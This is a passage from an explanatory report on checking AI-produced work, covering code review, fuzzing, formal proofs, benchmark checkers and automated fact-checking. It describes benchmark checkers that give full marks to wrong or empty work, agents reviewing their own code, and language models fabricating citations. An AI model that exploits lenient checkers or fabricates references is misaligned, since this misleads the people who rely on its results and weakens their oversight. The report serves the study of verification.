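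The tools matched human reviewers most often on wrong behaviour and unusual inputs, which are frequently visible in the changed lines. They did poorly on documentation and design. On maintainability (how easy the code is to understand and change later), they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. In one case, a human reviewer asked a developer to detect a particular computing environment the way the project already did elsewhere. The developer's version was not wrong in general, so nothing in the changed lines would have prompted the comment. This resembles the context flaws in the worked example but is harder to spot, because the rest of the code merely follows a custom that may not be written down.

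Newer models may narrow the gap, perhaps slowly. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model caught about 4% more labelled bugs in an early evaluation by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review.

In a much larger study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 open-source projects and used a model to classify the opening comments. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. About half of human reviewers' comments suggested improvements, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Such questions can expose a purpose flaw because the answers may reveal what the author was trying to do. AI reviewers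 seldom asked them, and at least 85% of the conversations they started ended after their first comment.

Reviewers on GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, can attach replacement code that the author can accept directly. Authors adopted 56.5% of such suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so authors adopted almost the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people. Based on the totals, authors adopted about 5,500 suggestions that dealt with defects from AI reviewers and about 330 from people. That comparison overstates the AI reviewers' advantage, since people often describe a defect in words and leave the author to write the fix. Still, a reviewer with a low adoption rate can contribute a lot if it reads enough code. The drawback is that authors did not adopt roughly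 73,000 of the AI suggestions.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of these rejected suggestions to find out why. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer had found a real problem even though its suggestion counted as a failure. In 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed the problem but no matching change appeared. The sample included only suggestions that had received a reply. Most comments by AI reviewers get none, and developers may ignore those for different reasons. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports earlier research which found that developers were more likely to act on comments that were concise, included code and came in response to a request.

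Adopted suggestions from AI reviewers added an average of 0.24 lines of code and made the code slightly more complex, while those from people added an average of 0.09 lines and made it slightly simpler. All of the study's comparisons are weakened by the fact that people and AI reviewers mostly commented on different code, and that AI may have written some of the comments from human accounts.

### Human reviewers in late 2026

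In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI that reads every code change relieves reviewers who cannot keep up at a large software company. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026, by which time 82% had used AI for review. Among respondents, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% found reviewing faster and 11% slower.

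Yet none of the four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because reviewers with the heaviest load were the most likely to try it. The survey data are too limited to settle this, since they record opinions at one moment and only about 9% of the people invited took part. But some of the time saved on reading evidently goes into checking the AI's comments, because 89% of those who dealt with such comments said they checked whether they were valid or relevant.

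In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. The results of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues support this division of labour, but it works only if people have time for the harder questions. In the survey, 47% said they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but damaged the normal way of viewing mail, which the team noticed only after merging the fix.

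Human comments have also declined in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for the others. AI reviewers may have taken over the minor remarks, or people may be reading less closely, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of comments alone.

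Many companies depend on reviewers that may share the blind spots of the code's author. In a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Companies continue to release new review products. For example, Anthropic released Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents, in beta in November, according to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026).

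Some researchers would go further and stop requiring human review of routine changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people rarely catch deep bugs by reading a diff, that they approve AI-written code because it looks right, and that mandatory human review therefore delays changes without providing real assurance. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change, with people stepping in only when the agent reports uncertainty or the change is especially risky. The evidence on hurried human reading supports part of this argument. But Monperrus also claims that agents can meet every goal of code review, whereas four AI tools together reproduced fewer than half of the human concerns that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues turned into tests. The proposal also depends on the agent identifying which changes need a person, and an agent without information about how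 people normally viewed their mail would have had no reason to flag the fix that broke it.

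## Testing every input

Testers run a program to see what it does, while reviewers have to work that out from the code. Most programs accept too many inputs to try them all, so testers can try a random sample, or every combination of a few settings at a time. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once, within stated bounds.

### Random inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or partly random inputs and recording the ones that make it crash. A crash is a convenient sign of failure because recognizing it doesn't require knowing what the program is for, so a fuzzer can run unattended for months.

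Random sampling is slow when only a few inputs cause trouble. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number and crashes on exactly one of the 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. At 1,000 tries a second, a fuzzer that picks values at random takes about 50 days on average to find the bad one. After 50 days, there is still a 37% chance that it has missed the value, and it needs about 150 days for a 95% chance of finding it. If the number has 64 bits instead, the average wait is about 585 million years.

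Modern fuzzers shorten the search by tracking which parts of the program run. If the program compares its input with the bad value one byte at a time, each correct byte makes the program run a little further. A fuzzer that keeps such inputs and varies only the next byte needs about 256 tries for each of the four bytes, so the whole search takes about a second. This shortcut fails when the program compares all four bytes in one step.

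If a fuzzer tries a million random inputs without a crash, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such inputs would cause one. But attackers look for bad inputs on purpose, and real users may send inputs quite unlike the fuzzer's.

Fuzzing still finds bugs that AI reviewers miss. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two of Google's tools on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep is an AI agent that reads new code changes and writes a test case for any bug it discovers. Between April and September 2026, Fuzzilli filed 178 vulnerability reports and BigSleep filed 95. One bug can cause several different crashes, and the reporting system sometimes files each one separately. After Groß removed duplicates, reports of intended behaviour and reports that led to no fix, Fuzzilli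 had 37 left and BigSleep had 45.

Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. That method tends to underestimate overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found roughly 60%. On either figure, many bugs could be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends using both. The comparison does not show which is cheaper per bug, since Google has not tuned either system for cost.

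A fuzzer that watches only for crashes cannot detect wrong answers. A function that returns a discount as "10" instead of "0.1" overcharges or undercharges customers without crashing. Such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). To catch them, the tester needs a rule that the output must obey. In *property-based testing*, a program generates inputs and checks a general rule on each one, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

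Someone has to think of the rules, and AI can help. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that reads code, infers rules that should hold and tests them on generated inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. The researchers checked the findings extensively by hand before reporting them, because an inferred rule can be wrong.

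### Small combinations of settings

Some failures appear only when two settings are combined. A shop's discount code might work for renewals and for gift cards, yet fail when a customer renews with a gift card. Ten on/off switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, but six tests are enough to try all four states of every pair of switches.

| Test | Switches that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
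| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Every switch is on in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two switches have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five share at least one test, so any two switches are both on in at least one test. Because their sets differ, each switch is also on in a test where the other is off. Both are off in test 1. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so the scheme can cover at most ten switches.

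The six tests can miss a failure that depends on three switches. For example, none of them turns on switches 1, 6 and 10 together. Covering every combination of three switches takes about twice as many tests.

How many conditions to test together depends on how many conditions real failures involve. The best-known evidence comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which analysed failure reports for several kinds of software. In medical devices, one or two conditions triggered 97% of the failures, and no failure needed more than four. In a web browser, one or two conditions triggered 76% of the failures and three or fewer triggered 95%, while the most complicated failures needed six. Testing all pairs would therefore have caught nearly all the device failures but could have missed about a quarter of the browser failures.

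These figures may make failures look simpler than they are. The study included only failures that someone had noticed, and a failure that requires eight unusual conditions may go unnoticed for years. Combinatorial testing also depends on choosing the right settings to combine. A tester who doesn't think to include gift cards as a setting will not test them, however many combinations the tests cover.

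### Proofs

A proof can cover more inputs than any computer could test. Suppose a program finds the midpoint between two positions in a list, *a* and *b*, by computing (*a* + *b*)/2. If *a* is no larger than *b*, then *a* + *b* lies between 2*a* and 2*b*, so the midpoint lies between *a* and *b*. This argument holds for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

The midpoint formula (*a* + *b*)/2 is mathematically correct but can still fail on a computer. A signed 32-bit number cannot exceed about 2.1 billion. If *a* and *b* are both two billion, their sum wraps round to about minus 295 million, and the "midpoint" is about minus 147 million. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the list-search function in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained this mistake for about nine years. Jon Bentley's textbook version, which he had proved correct, had the same mistake. It does no harm until a list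 has about a billion entries, which few testers would have tried. Bentley's proof was sound for numbers of unlimited size, but it did not account for the 32-bit limit.

*Formal verification* closes such gaps by describing the program, the machine and the required property in a precise language. A proof checker, which is also a program, then checks every step of the proof that the property holds. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker can be a small piece of code that people have verified separately.

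A proof checker is the clearest case of an evaluator that is much weaker than the model it checks. It could not write the program or find the proof, but it never skips a step. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes a single project in which Claude wrote a billion lines for the proof tool Rocq, far more than any group of people could read. The model has the harder task, because it must spell out its reasoning in steps small enough for a simple program to check.

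Anthropic worked on that project with Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. For each library, developers had already written small test programs, called entry points, that pass it the fuzzer's input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that, on any input under 64 MB, these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).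 The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs.

Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to patch the code before it could complete the proof. These libraries had been open to continuous fuzzing, so the bugs are direct evidence that proofs cover inputs that random testing misses. They do not show how often this happens, because a library that already passes its proof has no bug to count.

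The proofs are also limited to single-threaded programs running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a chip design. Most laptops and phones use other designs, and compiling the same library for one of those produces different machine code. But checking compiled code would also reveal errors that the compiler introduced. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that no entry point reaches, and a library that returns wrong answers without crashing can still satisfy them.

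### What the proof is about

A checker confirms that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, but someone still has to judge whether the specification is right. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had a model translate one of the company's software packages into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, because formalising code makes its assumptions explicit. But it did not establish that the code was correct, and they argue that the hard part is now choosing specifications and models rather than writing proofs.

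A high rate of successful proofs can show very little about whether programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a standard set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition that the result had to meet, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% tied the result to a condition defined in the separate specification. Claude was following its instructions, since the example in the prompt had no such condition either.

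Requiring the link to a specification removes empty proofs but not poor specifications. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of zero or more. A program that always returns 0 then passes, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that requires the link, and on two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may have other causes, such as an error in translating the program out of Dafny.

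Passing tests has similar limits. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that behaved correctly but wasn't usable as written because of poor tests, formatting or general code quality.

### Test coverage and fault detection

A test can run a line of code without checking the result, so researchers disagree about how well line coverage predicts how many bugs tests will catch.

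In the classic study, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They measured how much of the code each suite ran (its coverage) and how many small, deliberately added bugs it caught. Suites with more tests ran more code and caught more bugs. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted bugs caught no better than simple ones.

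Gopinath, Jensen and Groce reached a more favourable result in the same year. They used suites that developers had written for hundreds of Java projects, rather than random selections, and found that line coverage was a fairly good predictor of the share of added bugs a suite caught. In 2020 Chen and colleagues argued that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, because suites normally grow as people add tests to reach more of the code. Comparing suites of equal size therefore removes part of the effect it is meant to measure.

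Both sides can be right about different uses of coverage. Low coverage reliably indicates a gap, because a test cannot catch a bug in a line it never runs. Once almost every line runs, as in the AI-written tests mentioned earlier, differences in what the tests check matter more than differences in coverage.

### Checkers that accept wrong work

Tests also decide whether AI models succeed at the tasks in many *benchmarks*, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare them. These checkers run on every attempt, so their coverage is complete. Their detection rate is another matter. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the official checkers of six benchmarks by giving them work whose quality they already knew. For example, they took a correct solution and removed a step, which should make it fail, or added a harmless step, which should not. Running the modified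 solutions confirmed these faults:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faults in the official checker |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept work that is slightly wrong; 23 give full marks for doing nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 accept a correct fix after the removal of one block of changes |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
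| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept damaged output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accept damaged output |

The last two rows count only the tasks that ran properly in the researchers' own setup. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, which explains the unstable verdicts. The other checkers are mostly ordinary programs.

Most of the faults made checkers too lenient. In Agents' Last Exam, the checker for a task about customer transactions compares five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Another checker accepts a medical survival analysis whose survival times are random numbers. Some checkers were too strict, such as one that gave a zero for standard commands on a computing cluster. An AI agent did much of the search for faults in this benchmark. The count of 27 includes only tasks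 where a fault appeared in an actual run. Including suspected faults that a second agent tried and failed to refute, the total is 62.

AI-written checkers tend to err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had a model write new checkers without seeing the official tests or a correct solution. On Terminal-Bench, their best setup built on plain OpenCode rejected 89% of the faulty outputs derived from correct solutions, but it accepted only 45% of the correct solutions themselves. In some cases the model guessed an exact answer and wrote a checker that rejected everything else. Adding more checks made this worse unless the model also had instructions to keep each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. An evaluator that ran such checkers on every output would flag most of the faulty outputs, but also more than half of the correct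 ones.

### Telling an agent to test more

Coding agents can now write and run thousands of tests with little effort. Luu's *agentic testing* examined in 2026 whether asking them to do so is enough, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to write a program for Zstandard, a file-compression format, and hidden tests determined whether the result was correct. One group received no advice on testing. Others received a short instruction, such as to use fuzzing, a particular proof tool or test-driven development (writing the tests before the code), and a few received longer guides. Each of the 30 conditions had 160 runs, half at a higher effort setting.

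No instruction made a large difference. Agents with no advice scored well above average. A few conditions scored higher, including "Make no mistakes", which Luu had added as a joke. That instruction didn't change how the agents behaved, so gaps of that size are probably due to chance.

The agents' tests explain much of this. Agents told to fuzz mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid before reaching any difficult code. They generated random inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, and about half of those 10 runs found real bugs. Agents with proof tools mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic, and one proof just restated its own assumptions. Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests as agents given no advice, but their programs were worse.

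Many tests could not have caught the mistakes that agents made. One feature of the format splits data into four streams, and the agents often tested it with four identical streams. Such a test runs all the right lines of code but would miss any mix-up between the streams. Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* also reports similar results from 40 runs per condition on IMAP, a protocol for reading email.

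The agents in these experiments are given only the name of a technique, and an expert may get much more from the same tools. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* reports that a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produced much better software than any workflow that relied on review. This is one engineer's experience, and Luu acknowledges a bias from a decade at a company whose testing methods happen to suit AI agents.

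Luu also wrote a short guide that asked agents to list likely mistakes before coding and to choose inputs for which a mistaken program would give a different answer from a correct one. The guide had the highest score, though the agents followed it only in part. One agent recognized that the program might read bits in the wrong order, worked out the right order separately and wrote a test for it. But the test data was the same forwards and backwards, so the test passed even though the program had the order wrong.

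## Checking every factual claim

A checker can look up each fact in a written report, although the report, unlike a program, has no inputs to vary and does not crash when it is wrong. Most automated fact-checkers split a text into single claims, restore the context each claim needs, search for evidence, compare each claim with what they find, and combine the verdicts.

### From a passage to a verdict

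A passage about an invented bridge might read: "The Eldham Bridge opened in 1931. It was the longest in the county until 1974. Repairs after the 2019 flood cost £4 million." Even if all of this were true, every step in checking it could introduce an error.

The passage should yield three claims, but a model that splits text too finely may separate "it was the longest in the county" from "until 1974". Without the date, the claim seems to be about today and is false. Some texts do need splitting and rewriting. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8% of the sentences could not be true or false as written, often because they were fragments or too vague. After a model rewrote the text as simple claims, the figure was 0.4%. But splitting adds noise, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal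 methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on its benefits mixed.

A claim such as "It was the longest in the county until 1974" can't be checked without knowing what "it" is. The fact-checker has to add the names of the bridge and the county, and it can fill such gaps wrongly, for example by taking "repairs" to mean repairs to the whole town. Showing the model the full text alongside the claim avoids this rewriting, but the model may then treat the rest of the text as evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Given a claim and the passage that settled it, a small open model called LLM-jp-4 marked 54% of claims as supported. When it also saw the question and the full answer, it marked 93% as supported, apparently because it used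 the rest of the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

The search may turn up another bridge with the same name, or a news story from the week of the flood with an early estimate of £2 million. Niwa and colleagues measured how much harder the task becomes when a model has to find the evidence itself. They scored six models from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information). The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when they were given the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it among extracts from up to ten web pages. The two commercial models lost some accuracy when they had to read a longer extract, but almost no more when they also had to choose between pages. A real search is harder than this test because the deciding passage was always among the extracts.

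At the comparison step, the council's accounts might list the repairs at £3.96 million, and an overly strict checker would mark the claim false. Vague words also make claims hard to check. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, includes the claim that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy problem in the structure of the UN Security Council, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supports "most". Arithmetic is easier to settle. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data with a logic solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

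Finally, the checker combines the verdicts, usually into a percentage. If the repairs had really cost £14 million, the passage would score two out of three, the same as if it had given the wrong opening year, even though the error in the cost matters more to a reader who asked about it. In the Japanese test, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models were less accurate on those than on the supplementary ones, though the gap was statistically significant for only three models. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but its accuracy on the claims that answered the question was only 67.0%.

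### From crowd workers to experts

The best-known early system of this kind is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. It ran on GPT-3.5, according to *HalluLens* (2025), and judged each claim using Google search results. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times, and it was about 20 times cheaper than the annotators.

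If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all the facts, while the reverse was true of at most 7%. But the annotators were crowd workers, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, which would be little evidence that SAFE matches professional fact-checkers.

*@Grok Is This True?* examines about 1.67 million requests that users of the social network X made to the AI bots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Grok's ratings agreed with human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. By this measure, the bots were somewhat worse than a second professional, but no newsroom could answer that many requests.

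Specialists can also do badly when they work alone. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. The team hid 143 claims with known verdicts among the others, and 120 of these had a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. They misjudged 56 claims, and only 23 of the 143 had no planted error, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

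The specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI agent's verdicts, which came with reasons and evidence. In the first round their accuracy rose to 80.4%. They changed their minds on 32 of the 40 claims that they had got wrong and the agent had got right, and kept their verdicts on 19 of the 23 that they had got right and the agent had got wrong. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. After two more rounds with stronger agents, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

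Huang and colleagues then used the revised verdicts to test automated checkers. SAFE, rebuilt on the newer GPT-4.1, was right on 55.9% of claims. It recognised only 40.6% of the supported ones, because checkers of this type rely on short search snippets and often label a claim "unsupported" when the snippets are inconclusive. The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, combines breadth and depth by running varied searches to find relevant documents, then using detailed questions to examine each one. It was right on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Those scores are probably too high, since the specialists had revised their verdicts partly in response to DeepFact-Eval, but it also did well on three test sets built by other researchers.

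DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 per claim, or $348 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the total to about $63 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%. For comparison, Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators.

In medicine, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians spend 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements, with three clinicians assigned to each. On the type of statement where they agreed most, two clinicians gave the same verdict 88.5% of the time. The AI system matched the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, and Chung and colleagues conclude that it probably beats the average clinician. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because two clinicians who are each right 94% of the time and err independently will agree on only about 88.5% of statements. An average clinician could therefore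 still be more accurate than the system.

Human experts are also an unreliable standard for the claims that matter most. When at least one clinician had marked a statement as unsupported, agreement fell to about a third. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged five medical claims using the same research abstracts and could not agree on verdicts, even after several rounds of changes to the task. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant abstract.

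### Contradictions across an encyclopedia

A fact-checker can usually stop once it finds a good source, but a search for contradictions has to continue. Semnani and colleagues give the example of François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492. A checker that relies on the table will reject a true claim. In the widely used test set that contains this example, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

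CLAIRE, the system built by Semnani and colleagues, works in rounds, using what it has just read to plan the next search. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ or ask for an explanation of a technical term. The contradictions that people confirmed in its random sample of 700 facts imply that between 1.6% and 5.0% of the facts in the English Wikipedia, or 38 million to 122 million, contradict another. Semnani and colleagues found that people are generally good at judging a possible contradiction but struggle to find the pages that contain one, so a machine can search for contradictions and an editor can decide whether they are real.

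Many of the contradictions are simple once the two passages are side by side. In a separate collection of 331, more than half involved numbers, and in 23% of all cases the numbers differed by one, as when two articles date an event a year apart. CLAIRE helped find these cases, so the collection may lack subtler contradictions that CLAIRE tends to miss.

False alarms often come from missing context. CLAIRE has flagged rounded numbers, facts about different periods, and the Japanese and English titles of the same album as contradictions. It scores each fact by how likely it is to be contradicted. On a difficult test set, a contradicted fact scored higher than a consistent one about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That result used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

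### Fabricated citations and errors in papers

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist. Catching these citations takes little expertise, but someone has to look up every reference, and reviewers seldom do. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 fabricated citations in more than 50 of them. Each of these papers had passed review by three to five expert referees. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 275 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2025, up from 20 in 2024. Most contained only a few fabrications among many genuine references, which makes the fabrications hard to spot by hand.

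*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 900 working years. An automatic search of two large databases matched 95.1% of the titles. The researchers then used a model to remove entries that were not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked for on Google Scholar.

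Some genuine works are missing from every database, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the rate of unmatched references from before language models came into wide use. The excess implies about 147,000 fabricated citations in 2025 across the four collections they studied. This method estimates the total without identifying which citations are fabricated. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained.

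An author or editor needs to know which references are bad, which is harder to determine. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 were fabricated or had other problems, such as wrong authors.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
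| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Precision would be far lower on ordinary papers, where bad references are much rarer. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of citations in PubMed Central, a large medical archive, are fabricated. If RefChecker performed as it did in this test, then among 10,000 references at that rate it would find about 26 of the 27 fabrications but also flag about 5,000 genuine references.

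Better extraction and a second check can reduce the burden. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) extracted 9,281 references directly from the source files of 50 AI survey papers and verified 93.1% automatically. A second check and manual review of 326 doubtful cases found only 13 fabrications. Nine were "chimeric", meaning they combined details that did not belong together. Some had a working identifier, so a tool that tested only the identifier would have passed them. Even a perfect check that a work exists does not establish that it supports the sentence citing it.

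Finding errors in the body of a paper takes more understanding. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. A second pass by the model removed suspected false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average.

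One confirmed mistake shows how breadth and depth can overlap. A paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The checker could not search the web, so the correct figure must have come from its training. A human reviewer would have needed to know the dataset or look it up.

### True sentences that mislead together

The Eldham Bridge can also illustrate an error that no claim-by-claim check would catch:

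> In April 2019, the county council halved its budget for bridge maintenance. In November, a flood damaged the Eldham Bridge. Repairs cost £4 million.

Suppose all three sentences are true and a checker finds good evidence for each. The passage scores 100%, and most readers will conclude that the cut contributed to the damage. But if the national highways agency maintains this bridge, the council's budget never paid for its upkeep, and that conclusion is false. The text omits the fact that would correct it, as an engineer at the council would notice at once.

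A checker is more likely to catch a false connection when the text states it outright. One AI-written summary in the hospital study said that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube "due to worsening septic shock". The patient did have septic shock and a breathing tube, so both facts would have passed if checked separately. Chung and colleagues' system kept the words "due to" in the claim, compared it with the record, and found that the tube was for a procedure. In the bridge passage, readers have to infer the connection themselves. A checker could test that inference as a further claim, but it would first have to guess what readers are likely to infer.

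The order of events can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a case in which Mike was violent towards Amy, their relationship ended, and Amy later went out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing appears to have provoked the violence. The researchers made false summaries of this kind for 1,303 television episodes and literary texts by rearranging the events in correct summaries.

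They then measured how often a correct summary scored higher than a rearranged one. FactScore, which checks single facts, scored the correct summary higher 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The model behind it, GPT-4o mini, reached 64.2% when it read each summary as a whole, the best result of any existing method tested. Today's models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but they would help methods like FactScore much less, because those methods discard the order of events before they check anything. Zheng and colleagues also built a version that checks the order of events as well as the facts, and it did over 8% better than earlier claim-by-claim methods.

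Omissions are even harder to check, because the checker has no sentence to start from. Professional fact-checkers do consider them. The American site PolitiFact can rate a statement only "half true" because it leaves out important details, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) describes an automated approach that compares a news story with other coverage and asks a model which relevant facts are missing. This would help with the bridge if another newspaper had mentioned who maintains it. But every text leaves out most facts, so the model also has to judge which omissions would change a reader's mind.

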